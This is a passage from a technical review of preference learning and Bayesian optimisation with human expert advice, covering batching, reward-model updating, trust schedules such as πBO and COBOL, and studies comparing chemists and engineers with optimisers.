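where s depends on the scale of the features. With 10 features, c = 1, s = 1 and 100,000 rounds, that is about 133 batches, with an average of 750 pairs to choose from in each. The limit on regret rises by a factor of only √2. The number of questions may not fall, though. In the worst case, any learner whose regret grows as √T needs a number of answers proportional to T.

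Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a program supplying preferences based on the task's built-in reward. All the versions performed nearly as well as a learner given the true reward. The version that selected informative pairs performed best and used far fewer preferences. It still ran reinforcement learning in every round, so batching saved people's time without reducing this part of the computation.

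The paper describes the method as the first to allow parallel answers in online learning from preferences, even for problems as simple as dueling bandits. But *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) had already analysed a learner that sends out its comparisons in B batches. Its upper bound on regret contains the factor T^(1/B), where T is the number of comparisons. For a million comparisons, this factor is 1,000 with two batches, 10 with six and 2.7 with fourteen. The lower bound contains the same factor, so regret is bound to be high with very few batches. *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022) shows that, for a fixed list of options with a Condorcet winner, a learner with about log T batches (14 for a million comparisons) can nearly match the best known results for learners that update after every answer.

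### The cost of keeping a preference model up to date

After each answer or batch, the learner has to revise its model of people's preferences. The main methods differ in how their costs grow:

| Method | Work for an update after n answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Processes all n answers, usually several times | Slower with every answer |
| Incremental updating | Processes only the new answers | Relies on a summary of the old ones |
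| Ensemble of k separate models | k times the work for one model | Members may share the same errors |
| Exact Gaussian process | Grows as n³ | Impractical for large datasets |
| Sparse Gaussian process with m reference points | Grows as n × m² | Can miss detail between the reference points |

A learner that retrains on all its data after each of 6,400 comparisons processes 20.5 million comparisons in total, even with only one pass each time. The method in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoids reprocessing old comparisons by storing only the current weights and a matrix that summarises how much information past answers gave about each combination of features. A new answer then changes well-established weights only a little and uncertain ones more.

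Li and colleagues tested this on a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 6,400 comparisons chosen for their uncertainty. Incremental updating reached 70.4% accuracy in 1,489 seconds, while the standard method reached 69.8% in 4,982 seconds. Choosing the comparisons added only about 2% to the running time of either method. The answers were stored labels from the UltraFeedback dataset. The paper describes these as human, but the dataset's creators obtained the underlying ratings from GPT-4. The theory assumes that the features stay fixed, so if training changes the whole network, the matrix describes outdated features.

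Ensembles need not multiply the amount of computation if their members share one main network, as they did in the Gemma experiment. Tuyls and colleagues avoid extra networks by calculating novelty from 512 numbers derived from the model's activations. This is simpler, but it measures how unusual a reply is rather than how uncertain the learner is about people's opinion of it.

The slowest part of fitting a Gaussian process is working with a table of correlations between every pair of options. This is easy with 50 experiments, but with 20,000 chatbot replies the table has 400 million entries and each fit takes around 8 trillion operations. A sparse Gaussian process summarises the data with a smaller set of reference points. With 200 of them, each fit takes about 800 million operations, 10,000 times fewer. Learning from comparisons takes several such fits per update, because the learner has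 to approximate the updated distribution step by step.

### Waiting for people

If an experiment takes six hours and a chemist takes another six to comment on the result, a laboratory that waits for every comment runs half as many experiments. Yu and colleagues suggest that the learner could consult the expert only when its model is very uncertain or when several candidates look equally good. This reduces interruptions, but the equipment still stands idle during each one.

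Kristiadi and colleagues let the search continue without the expert. One process chooses and runs experiments. A second shows the expert pairs of past candidates, fits a preference model to any answers and saves it. Before each experiment, the first process loads the latest saved version and picks the candidate with the highest

random draw of the predicted result + γ × random draw of the expert's score

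In the simulations where occasional advice improved the search, each round had only a 10% chance of bringing three new comparisons, for an average of fewer than 100 over a whole search. However, the simulated rater knew the true optimum and never made a mistake, so its advice was far better than a real expert could give. The study also counted rounds instead of hours, so it did not measure how much time the second process saves.

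Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the expert's advice made one search worse because they kept γ at 1 throughout. Suppose candidate A has draws of 0.6 for the result and 0.1 for the expert's score, and candidate B has 0.4 and 0.5. With γ = 1, the learner runs B (0.9 against 0.7). With γ = 0.2, it runs A (0.62 against 0.50). They recommend lowering γ as measurements accumulate. They also found that choosing the expert's questions by mutual information did worse than choosing random pairs on all the test problems.

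A Gaussian process has settings that determine, for example, how quickly the correlation between two experiments falls with the distance between them. Averaging over many plausible settings gives better estimates of uncertainty than picking one, but sampling them is slow. *Work While They Sleep* (Sutter, Comas-Leon and colleagues, 2026) does the sampling while the experiment is running. When the result arrives, the learner only has to reweight the samples by how well each predicted it. With two sampled settings, if one gave the observed yield a probability density of 0.08 and the other gave it 0.02, their weights are 80% and 20%.

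Suppose the sampling takes ten minutes, choosing the next experiment takes one, and each experiment lasts at least ten. The equipment then waits about one minute between experiments instead of eleven. In tests on 15 standard problems and three sets of real experimental data, none involving people, Sutter and colleagues reduced the delay about tenfold with a common kernel and 70- to 110-fold with a more complex one. The search performed as well as it did with the slow method. Reweighting becomes unreliable after a very surprising result, because nearly all the weight may fall on a few samples. Comparisons should suit this approach even better, because they have only two possible answers and the learner could prepare the next question for both while the person is reading.

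A learner that continues without waiting for answers must also decide how to treat those that never arrive. In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that stops waiting for an answer after M rounds. If it records a missing answer as a loss for the first option, its estimates are biased. For example, if people prefer the first option 70% of the time and 80% of answers arrive, the recorded win rate is 56%, and the estimated gap in scores falls from 0.85 to 0.24. Wang and colleagues correct this by dividing each recorded win by the share of answers that arrive, which restores the 70%. Their upper bound on regret grows in proportion to M and to the inverse of that share.

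The correction assumes that the learner knows this share and that an answer's chance of being late doesn't depend on which option it favors. In the kidney study, however, people took longer over unusual answers on contested pairs. If 90% of the usual answers arrived in time but only 60% of the unusual ones, a true preference of 70% would look like 78% among the answers received. The learner would overestimate the gap in scores, and collecting more answers under the same deadline would not correct the error.

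## Expert advice in the search for a measurable best design

When an instrument can measure the goal, such as a reaction's yield, a learner with enough time and money could find the best design without expert advice. Advice is therefore worth having only if it saves more experiments than it wastes.

### Forms of advice

Experts can advise a search in four main ways:

| Form of advice | What the expert does | What it asks of them |
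|---|---|---|
| Belief about the optimum | States where the best design probably lies, usually once at the start | Expressing experience as a probability for every combination of settings |
| Proposed experiment | Names the settings to test next | Exact numbers, and attention in every round |
| Comparison | Says which of two designs will perform better | Only a relative judgement, but many of them |
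| Acceptance or rejection | Says whether a proposed experiment is worth running | A judgement of one design against a standard of their own |

A chemist could easily sketch a probability curve for one temperature, but few could do the same for ten interacting settings. Some methods make beliefs easier to state. *HapBO* (2026) converts a description in ordinary language, from an expert or a language model, into a function that scores each design between 0 and 1. ColaBO, another such method, draws many possible objective functions from its statistical model and gives more weight to those whose best designs fit the expert's belief. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that ColaBO accepts a belief only at the start, so an adviser can't revise it as results come in.

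Experts can most reliably get their ideas tested by proposing experiments themselves. Savage and del Rio Chanona object that methods that only adjust the acquisition rule don't guarantee the expert any influence over which experiments the laboratory runs. But they also report a hypothesis that experts hinder the later stages of a search because they often change only one or two variables at a time. In the procedure Yu and colleagues describe, an expert who rejects a whole shortlist can propose an alternative.

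Comparisons and accept-or-reject labels let experts use knowledge that they can't put into numbers. In *Looping in the Human* (2023), Adachi, Planden and colleagues note that chemistry models often describe a material by only a few features because data are scarce. A chemist may know something relevant that these features don't capture.

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, recommend asking experts for accept-or-reject labels. They argue that comparisons can form cycles and that people can't always say which of two designs is better. However, an unsure expert may find it just as hard to accept or reject a single design, and may raise their standard once the search has found a good one. Xu and colleagues also point out that their method outperformed methods using other forms of advice, but those methods also differed in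 how far they trusted the expert. In a fairer test, they had a simulated expert propose exact settings within their own algorithm, and this worked less well than labels, particularly in later rounds.

### Choosing between an experiment and a question

Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimisation, the method of Haltia and colleagues, combines an expert's comparisons with measurements in a single Gaussian process. At each step, the learner:

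1. fits the model to all the measurements and comparisons so far;
2. finds the experiment and the comparison with the greatest expected gain;
3. divides each gain by its cost;
4. carries out the action with the higher result, and returns to step 1.

When the budget runs out, the learner recommends the design with the best prediction, even if nobody has tested it. The gain from an action is therefore

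expected best prediction after the result − best prediction now

Suppose an experiment uses 10 units of the budget and a comparison uses 1. The learner predicts a yield of 70% for each of two unrelated designs, A and B, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it measured A precisely, A's yield would exceed 70% half the time, by 4 points on average. Otherwise, the learner would recommend B and lose nothing. The expected gain is therefore 2 points.

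The learner could instead ask an expert whose judgement of each design has a standard error of 5 points. This expert picks the better of two designs 76% of the time when the yields differ by 5 points. The update formula for comparisons raises the prediction for the preferred design by 0.80 × 25/10 = 2 points. Asking the expert has the same expected gain as running the experiment and costs a tenth as much, so the learner asks the expert.

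Now suppose the learner has measured A at 74% and still predicts 70 ± 5 for B. Measuring B has a 21% chance of revealing a better design, and the expected gain is 0.6 points. If the expert preferred B in a comparison, B's prediction would rise only to 73.2%. The learner would recommend A whatever the expert said, so the comparison has no expected gain:

| Situation | Action | Expected gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
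|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither design measured | Measure A | 2.0 points | 10 | 0.2 |
| Neither design measured | Compare A and B | 2.0 points | 1 | 2.0 |
| A measured at 74% | Measure B | 0.6 points | 10 | 0.06 |
| A measured at 74% | Compare A and B | 0 points | 1 | 0 |

This calculation covers only one step ahead. Two answers in favour of B would raise its prediction to about 75% and change the recommendation, but the learner leaves this possibility out when it calculates the value of the first answer. Calculating the best whole sequence of actions would be intractable.

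### Results with simulated experts

Haltia and colleagues tested the method without human experts. A program answered each comparison using the true values of a standard test function plus a small random error. An experiment cost 5 units, a comparison cost 1, and the total budget was 150. The table shows average final scores over 50 runs, where 1 is the best possible:

| Test problem | Both sources | Measurements only | Comparisons only | Random measurements |
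|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2 variables) | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| Hartmann (6 variables) | 0.984 | 0.929 | 0.874 | 0.464 |
| Branin–Currin (2 variables, 2 objectives) | 0.999 | 0.853 | 0.912 | 0.818 |
| VLMOP2 (2 variables, 2 objectives) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.955 | 0.994 |

Using both sources helped on two of the four problems and made no difference on the others. The VLMOP2 problem is a weak test of the method because random measurements did almost as well. On the Hartmann problem, the learner spent 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons, but only 4% of the last quarter. It used comparisons to find a promising region and experiments to find the best point within it.

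The two-objective results above assume that the decision-maker adds the objectives with equal weights. When the score was instead the lower of the two weighted objectives, the method averaged 0.782 on VLMOP2, below the 0.911 for random measurements. It improved faster than a standard measurement-only method early on but then fell behind.

Haltia and colleagues also varied the costs on the Hartmann problem. When an experiment cost ten times as much as a comparison, the learner spent 36% of its budget on about 54 comparisons, which left enough for nine experiments, and the average score was 0.924. The learner spent only 3% on comparisons when the two cost the same, and nothing when a comparison cost twice as much as an experiment.

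The learner estimates from the data how large the expert's errors are, so it can rely less on an unreliable expert. When the errors were as large as the typical variation between designs, comparisons took up 31% of the first quarter of the budget instead of 95%. The final score dipped at an error of 0.3 because the learner kept requesting comparisons that no longer helped much. It recovered at higher error levels, where the learner stopped requesting them sooner.

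These tests do not cover an expert who is consistently wrong. Suppose a chemist believes that a higher temperature always increases the yield, when the yield peaks at 80 °C. The chemist will pick 100 °C over 90 °C every time. The model assumes that the errors in these answers are independent, so each repeated answer strengthens the wrong conclusion until measurements contradict it. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's mental model may differ from reality and leave the problem for future work.

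### Trust that fades on a schedule

A simple safeguard is to give the expert less influence as measurements accumulate. In πBO, which Hvarfner and colleagues introduced in 2022, the expert states a belief about where the best design lies. As Adachi and colleagues describe it, the learner in round t runs the experiment with the highest

acquisition score × belief^(γ/t)

where γ is greater than 1 and controls how long the belief remains influential. Suppose the expert thinks design A is four times as likely as design B to be the best, but B has twice A's acquisition score. With γ = 10, and if the scores stay the same, the choice changes as follows:

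| Round | Factor in A's favour from the belief | Factor in B's favour from the score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,000,000 | 2 | A |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | A |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 100 | 1.15 | 2 | B |

In practice, testing A would change its acquisition score, and the learner might move on to another design that the expert favoured. The belief must also give every design some probability. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so an expert who ruled out the best design would prevent the learner from ever testing it.

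CoExBO, the method of Adachi and colleagues, learns the expert's belief from comparisons. Each round, the learner suggests two experiments and shows how much each variable contributed to its predictions. The expert picks one, the laboratory runs it, and the learner updates its models of the objective and of the expert's preferences. Over time, the two suggestions become more alike, so the expert's choice matters less. Adachi and colleagues prove a no-harm guarantee for this method, but Xu and colleagues say the guarantee covers only searches over a discrete set of designs.

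*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) uses a similar schedule. In round t, the learner adds γt² times the measurement model's variance to the variance of the expert's opinion. With γ = 0.01 and both original variances equal to 1, the expert's variance is 1.01 in round 1, 2 in round 10 and 101 in round 100. If the learner weights each source by the inverse of its variance, the expert's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 33% and then to 1%. The paper defines "no-harm" as an asymptotic property, so it describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit.

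The schedule reduces the influence of good and bad experts at the same rate, and someone has to choose that rate before knowing how good the expert is. If the campaign in the πBO example lasted only 15 rounds, the belief would still favour A by a factor of 2.5 in the last round. A laboratory could make the influence fade faster, but good advice would then lose its influence sooner too.

### Splitting the experiments evenly

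In *BO-Muse* (2023), the expert proposes one experiment in each batch and the algorithm proposes another, and both learn from the results. The paper proves that the search converges whatever the expert proposes, and that it can converge faster than a standard search if the expert behaves as assumed. The paper assumes that the expert has an implicit Gaussian process in mind, possibly with the wrong kernel, and balances exploration against exploitation in a particular way.

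Adachi and colleagues object to splitting experiments evenly between an expert and an algorithm when one is clearly better, because the weaker partner's half is wasted. If each chooses 10 of 20 experiments, the expert's 10 are wasted when the expert's proposals are useless, and the algorithm's 10 are wasted when the expert is much better.

### COBOL's model of the expert

COBOL, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses measurements to decide when to follow the expert. It keeps two separate models. A Gaussian process predicts the yield from measurements alone. A second model predicts whether the expert would reject a design, using a hidden rejection score g:

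P(expert rejects design x) = logistic(g(x))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of rejection. The learner keeps every sufficiently smooth function g that fits the expert's labels nearly as well as the best such function, so each design has a range of plausible rejection scores. The labels never change the predicted yields, whereas a mistaken comparison in Haltia and colleagues' method changes them directly.

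Written for a search that maximises yield, each round works as follows:

1. The learner finds an ordinary candidate, the design with the highest optimistic estimate of the yield. This estimate is the prediction plus β times the uncertainty, as in the upper-confidence rule.
2. It finds an expert-guided candidate, the design with the highest value of the optimistic yield minus λ times the lowest plausible rejection score.
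3. It checks the guided candidate against the measurements. If the candidate fails either of the two checks below, the laboratory runs the ordinary one.
4. If the guided candidate passes and its range of rejection scores is wide, the learner asks the expert for a label. The laboratory runs the experiment if the expert accepts it. If not, the learner updates its model of the expert and looks for new candidates.
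5. If the guided candidate passes and its range is narrow, the laboratory runs it without asking.

The two checks are:

- The guided candidate's optimistic yield must be at least as high as the best pessimistic yield of any design. The pessimistic yield is the prediction minus β times the uncertainty.
- The ordinary candidate's uncertainty must be at most η times the guided candidate's uncertainty. Xu and colleagues use η = 3.

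Suppose β is 1 and the best pessimistic yield is 72%. The learner predicts a yield of 68 ± 6% for the guided candidate, and the ordinary candidate has an uncertainty of 9. The guided candidate passes both checks because it could reach 74% and 9 is less than 3 × 6 = 18. After several experiments in that region, the learner predicts 71 ± 2% for a new guided candidate. This one could still reach 73%, but 9 is more than 3 × 2 = 6, so the laboratory runs the ordinary candidate. The expert's advice can direct experiments to a region only while the learner's uncertainty there remains high enough.

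The learner also adjusts the weight λ from data. After each round, it adds to λ a small multiple of the guided candidate's lowest plausible rejection score, without letting λ fall below zero. With a multiple of 0.02 and λ = 1, a score of 1 raises λ to 1.02, and a score of −1 lowers it to 0.98. Xu and colleagues describe λ as a level of trust, but it depends on whether the expert would probably reject the candidate, not on whether the expert's past judgements proved correct, so an expert who keeps rejecting good designs could push λ up.

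The two checks protect against bad advice, and Xu and colleagues confirm that their no-harm proof does not depend on λ. The setting η stays fixed throughout the search, but the learner's reliance on the expert changes because the uncertainties in the second check change with each measurement.

### How quickly requests for labels become rarer

COBOL also has what Xu and colleagues call a handover guarantee, meaning that the share of rounds in which it requests a label falls towards zero. The learner no longer needs labels once it can predict the expert's answers well enough.

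The limit on the number of labels depends on the kernel that models the expert's belief. Over T rounds, it grows as (log T)³ with a linear kernel. With the squared exponential kernel, which allows smooth curves of many shapes, it grows as (log T)^(3(d+1)), where d is the number of variables. Ignoring constants, the limit falls below one label per round after about 94 rounds with the linear kernel, and after about 10²⁰ rounds with the squared exponential kernel and three variables.

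Xu and colleagues used the squared exponential kernel in their experiments, so the theorem does not explain why label requests levelled off there. The experiments themselves are better evidence, since requests levelled off in most tests with simulated experts, though not yet on a function with five variables. In the battery-design tests, COBOL's label requests stopped partway through, while the competing methods kept involving the expert until the end.

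### Battery tests with four experts

Xu and colleagues recruited four people with post-doctoral knowledge of lithium-ion batteries. Electrolytes carry ions between a battery's electrodes, and the aim was to find those with the highest ionic conductivity. The search had four tasks, each with three adjustable variables.

The researchers created the test problems by fitting functions to published measurements and adding random noise, without making any batteries. Before seeing any results, each expert labelled 50 randomly chosen designs per task, or 200 in total. During the searches, a model fitted to each expert's labels supplied the advice in that expert's place.

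The researchers also asked the experts to choose experiments by hand. Their expertise was much more useful on some tasks than on others:

| Electrolyte | What the experts expected | How this compared with the data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard liquid | A peak near 30% ethylene carbonate and 1 mole of salt per litre | Informative about two variables, with the third uncertain | COBOL beat all the other methods |
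| Liquid with methyl acetate, a solvent unfamiliar to them | A peak near 1.5 moles of salt per litre | Close to the true peak at 1.35 | COBOL beat all the other methods, and the experts' own choices beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation |
| Polymer with ceramic particles | Steady improvement with more ceramic, and a best intermediate particle size | The reverse: a best intermediate amount of ceramic, and steady improvement with smaller particles | The experts' own choices were worse than random, and COBOL matched ordinary Bayesian optimisation |
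| Ionic liquid | Steady change with each ingredient | Curves with one or two peaks | The experts' own choices were worse than random, and COBOL matched ordinary Bayesian optimisation |

In the polymer task, the experts correctly expected particles to clump together and reduce conductivity, which explained why too much ceramic was harmful. But they also expected the effect to depend on particle size. Thorough milling had kept the small particles in the published samples from clumping.

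The competing methods differed in how much they relied on the expert. CoExBO and a method that lets the expert override the algorithm both performed poorly on the polymer and ionic-liquid tasks. The override method used more expert input when the experts were wrong, because they intervened when they disagreed with the algorithm. A more conservative method, which alternates between the expert's choices and the algorithm's, performed about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation on these tasks. COBOL was the only method that did well on all four tasks.

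With only four experts, the results were noisy. The tests also made the problem easier for COBOL in one way, because the fitted models generated answers using the same kind of rejection score that COBOL assumes. Real experts may change their standards or contradict themselves in ways these models do not capture.

The fitted models also could not learn from the results as a person would. In a separate simulation of an expert who improves over time, Xu and colleagues had the learner discard all but the five most recent labels. This gave slight early gains at best and greatly increased the number of label requests.

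Xu and colleagues consider the time spent on labeling negligible in battery development. A label took from a few seconds to several minutes, while making and testing a prototype cell takes at least a week. At five minutes each, 50 labels would take just over four hours. A project with faster experiments might gain more from running a few extra tests than from collecting labels.

### The premises of the no-harm guarantee

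COBOL's no-harm argument assumes nothing about the expert's accuracy. It has three main premises:

1. With high probability, every design's true yield lies within its predicted range, from the pessimistic estimate to the optimistic one.
2. The laboratory runs a guided candidate only if it passes both checks.
3. Each experiment reduces the learner's uncertainty, so the uncertainties of the chosen designs add up slowly over many experiments, whoever suggested them.

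By the first premise, the best possible yield can't exceed the ordinary candidate's optimistic estimate, which is the highest of all. The first check ensures that the guided candidate's range reaches at least as high as the bottom of the ordinary candidate's range. The loss from running the guided candidate is therefore at most the widths of the two ranges added together:

loss ≤ 2β × (uncertainty of ordinary candidate + uncertainty of guided candidate)

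By the second check, this is at most

2β × (1 + η) × uncertainty of guided candidate

In the example with uncertainties of 9 and 6, a guided experiment could lose up to 30 points compared with the best design, while the ordinary candidate could lose up to 18. Losses this large can't continue for long, because by the third premise the uncertainties must shrink. The limit on total regret therefore grows at the same rate as it would without the expert.

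The first premise is the most doubtful in practice. It requires a suitable kernel and a correct limit on how sharply the yield can vary. In the experiments, the learner started with three random measurements and estimated the kernel's settings as it went. If the predicted range is too narrow, the true yield may lie outside it, and the checks then use the wrong numbers. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation has the same weakness, but bad advice could make it worse by concentrating early measurements in an unrepresentative region.

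The second premise holds because it is part of the algorithm. The third is a mathematical result for common kernels. It concerns only the number of experiments, not the time spent on proposals that the expert rejects.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion allows some harm, because two searches have the same convergence rate even if one always has twice the regret of the other. Xu and colleagues state that bad advice can multiply the regret limit by (2 + η)/4, which is 1.25 when η = 3. The inequalities above suggest a larger factor, because for the same uncertainty, the limit for a guided experiment is 1 + η times the limit for an ordinary one, or 4 times when η = 3.

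If regret grows roughly as √T, a learner whose limit is 1.25 times as high needs about 1.6 times as many experiments to guarantee the same average regret, and one whose limit is 4 times as high needs 16 times as many. These are worst-case limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But a laboratory that can run only 20 experiments can't rely on a guarantee that might require 32 or 320.

### Bad advice in a short campaign

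Suppose an ordinary search would find an excellent electrolyte in 20 experiments, and bad advice adds 10 more. If each experiment takes a week and the project has funding for 20 weeks, the search with bad advice runs out of funding before it finds the electrolyte. The two searches can still have the same convergence rate, because a fixed delay does not change the long-run rate.

Xu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their theorem does not promise faster convergence when the advice is good. They give the example of an expert who knows which region contains the best design but can't distinguish between designs within it. This expert spares the learner many early experiments but doesn't change the long-run rate, because the learner still has to search that region. By the same reasoning, the long-run rate does not reflect the early harm that a bad expert causes.

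They also reply that a proof of faster convergence would need unrealistic assumptions, such as an expert whose knowledge is more precise than the model's across the whole range of designs. Their appendix describes a version of COBOL that relies entirely on the expert and searches only designs the expert would probably accept. If those designs make up a tenth of the possibilities, the limit on regret falls to about a tenth of its original value. But if the expert wrongly rejects the best design, this version may never test it. Xu and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between speed when the advice is good and safety when it is bad, and they favour safety in their main algorithm.

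Their final reply is that battery researchers are often reluctant to hand expensive decisions to an opaque algorithm, and want to take part even when their own knowledge is uncertain. A worst-case guarantee gives these researchers a reason to try such a system. This is a good argument for a safeguard, but researchers planning a short campaign also need to know how much they could lose within their budget.

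Xu and colleagues tested COBOL on a mathematical function with four variables, using simulated experts of varying reliability. Even with the most hostile expert, who rejected the best design more than 99% of the time, COBOL converged at about the same rate as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In longer runs, it reached the same regret even with η set to 100, which gives the expert's suggestions far more room. However, these runs show only that the search recovers eventually, and a laboratory may not be able to afford the extra experiments.

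The polymer and ionic-liquid tasks are more relevant because the mistaken beliefs came from real experts. On these tasks, COBOL kept up with ordinary Bayesian optimisation within the length of the test. Kristiadi and colleagues' learner had no check like COBOL's, and a simulated rater who favoured the wrong designs pulled its search towards them.

Good advice can also do harm if getting it uses too much of the budget. Haltia and colleagues tested CoExBO with a budget of 150 units and nearly error-free answers. On the Branin problem, it scored 0.767 on average, compared with 0.950 for random measurements. When CoExBO began with 100 comparisons, these used two-thirds of the budget, leaving enough for at most ten experiments, and the average score fell to 0.706. CoExBO's no-harm guarantee does not account for the budget used by the questions. Its scores varied widely between runs, and Haltia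 and colleagues were testing it against their own method, so the exact gap is uncertain.

A newer approach trains a neural network on many optimisation problems in advance so that it can suggest experiments directly. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) extends this idea to expert feedback that may or may not be useful. In principle, such a network could learn how much weight to give early advice in a campaign of a given length. Its training problems would need to include the kinds of mistakes real experts make, such as expecting the right effect from the wrong variable.

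A laboratory can also limit the damage from bad advice by capping the number of experiments the expert chooses. If the expert may choose 4 of 20 experiments, bad choices waste at most those 4 and leave 16 for the algorithm. The cap also limits what a good expert can contribute, so the laboratory might raise it once the expert's first few choices have beaten the algorithm's.

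## What human experts have added in laboratories and design studies

A person and an algorithm show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. Suppose a chemist needs 40 experiments to reach a target yield and an algorithm needs 25. They show complementarity if they need 20 experiments together, but not if they need 30, which is better than the chemist alone but worse than the algorithm alone.

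To test whether a person and an algorithm do better together than either does alone, researchers have to measure the person, the algorithm and the team on the same budget. The algorithm also has to be good. Suppose a chemist working with an algorithm needs 20 experiments. If a better algorithm would have needed only 18 by itself, the chemist was just making up for poor software.

### Fifty chemists against an optimiser

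In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) turned a real reaction into an online game. The reaction uses a palladium catalyst, and its yield depends on the ligand (a molecule that binds to the palladium), the base, the solvent, the temperature and the concentration. The researchers had already run all 1,728 combinations that players could choose in the laboratory, so the game returned a measured yield for every choice.

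Fifty players from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and four universities took part, ranging from graduate students to professors and industrial process chemists. Each picked five experiments per round for up to 20 rounds. A Bayesian optimiser played 50 times with the same batch size, starting from five random experiments.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' yields were 15% higher than the optimiser's in the first five experiments, but that the optimiser had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. Its lead became statistically significant after 25 experiments. All 50 of its runs found the best yield, while 28 of the 50 players came within 1% of it and 32 within 5%. The paper states that none of the experts found the global optimum, but a difference of less than 1% would hardly matter to a chemist.

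Some of the players' shortfall came from stopping early, often because they believed they had found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues therefore calculated two limits on how well the players might have done. For the lower limit, they assumed that players who stopped would never have improved, and for the upper limit, that they would have reached 100% in their next round. The optimiser clearly beat the lower limit and roughly matched the upper one. The three best sets of conditions all used an unconventional ligand, which the optimiser found quickly. Shields and colleagues suggest that chemists may favour ligands they know from related reactions.

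To test people and the algorithm together, the researchers restarted the optimiser from the chemists' first five choices instead of random ones. This gave it a better start but left its later progress largely unchanged. The two versions differed significantly only in rounds 1, 8 and 9. On this reaction, the chemists' choices helped the optimiser very little, because it could recover from a random start within a few rounds.

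The test covers only a small part of what a chemist might contribute. The rules barred players from using books, websites or colleagues' advice, and they could not add a ligand to the menu. The optimiser had some help, since the researchers had tuned its settings on data from six other palladium-catalysed reactions.

### Engineers first, algorithm last

Early human input should be worth more when good options are rarer. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) studied a problem with few good options at Lam Research, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide by adjusting 11 settings, including pressure, power and gas flows. The hole had to meet several specifications at once, and a random combination of settings had a 0.003% chance of meeting them all.

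The engineers tested their recipes in an etching simulator. Three had more than seven years of experience and three had less than one. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes added another $1,000. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

The researchers then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation on the task 100 times each. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target at a lower cost than the best engineer. The researchers let one unsuccessful run continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

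In the combined strategy, the best engineer started the search and an algorithm finished it. The algorithm received the engineer's results up to a hand-over point, along with a narrower range for the settings. After that, the engineer had no further say. The researchers tried five hand-over points, labelled A to E. The table shows how often each method beat $105,000 without help and with the least help, at point A:

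| Method | No human help | Hand-over at point A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation with a linear model | under 1% | 20% |
| Bayesian optimisation with a Parzen estimator | 2% | 43% |
| Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process | 11% | 42% |

At point A, all three combinations were still more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. The best results came at point C, where the Gaussian process version had a median cost of $52,000, including the engineer's share. After point C, the total cost rose again.

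The pattern follows from how the costs add up:

total cost = engineer's spending before the hand-over + algorithm's spending after it

Suppose the algorithm costs $95,000 to run if it takes over after the engineer has spent $20,000, $15,000 if it takes over at $40,000, and $12,000 if it takes over at $70,000. The totals are $115,000, $55,000 and $82,000. Increasing the engineer's spending from $20,000 to $40,000 cuts the algorithm's cost by $80,000, but spending another $30,000 cuts it by only $3,000, so the engineer should stop at $40,000.

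The engineers made rapid progress at first, then struggled to meet all the specifications together. In 95% of their recipes, they changed only one or two settings. Changing so few helps a person understand what each setting does, but the settings interact near the target. The algorithms changed many settings at once.

The engineer helped partly by ruling out bad regions. Within the narrower range, a random recipe had a 0.27% chance of success, about 90 times the chance in the full range. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing in the narrower range would succeed for less than $105,000 about 13% of the time, not counting what the engineer spent. That is slightly better than the best algorithm did over the full range. A laboratory could therefore gain a good deal by asking an experienced engineer for sensible limits, even if the engineer runs no experiments.

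By the definition above, this is complementarity: the combination cost about half as much as the best engineer alone, and the algorithms alone rarely matched that engineer. It is the clearest case among the studies described here, but several features of the test favoured the combination:

- The algorithms working alone began with 32 random recipes. These cost at least $32,000, nearly a third of the engineer's total, before the algorithms had chosen anything.
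- The engineers saw pictures of the etched hole, while the algorithms received only measurements.
- The algorithms had no knowledge of earlier etching processes. Kanarik and colleagues acknowledge that building such knowledge into the model might compete with their strategy.

The human benchmark is also a single attempt by one person, because an engineer who has solved the task already knows the answer and cannot repeat it from scratch 100 times, as an algorithm can. The same V-shaped cost curve appeared with other engineers, though the savings depended on the pairing of engineer and algorithm.

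The simulator is another limitation. In the talk *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, Gottscho, a co-author of the study, describes the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive" of real etching.

The main obstacle to using the strategy is knowing when to hand over to the algorithm. The researchers identified point C by running every option 100 times, whereas a factory develops a process once. Kanarik and colleagues leave open how to recognise the right moment in advance. They expect it to come later when there are more settings to explore, and much earlier when a process only needs retuning for a new machine. They also warn that engineers may find it hard not to intervene after the handover, because the algorithm's exploratory recipes can look like a waste of wafers.

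The size of the search helps reconcile the two contests. The chemists chose from 1,728 options, and the optimiser usually found the best one within 50 experiments. In the etching task, 50 random recipes would almost certainly all have missed, so knowing where to look was worth tens of thousands of dollars. The engineer also handed over many rounds of results and a restricted range, whereas the chemistry game began with five experiments.

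### What the Novartis chemists' score captured

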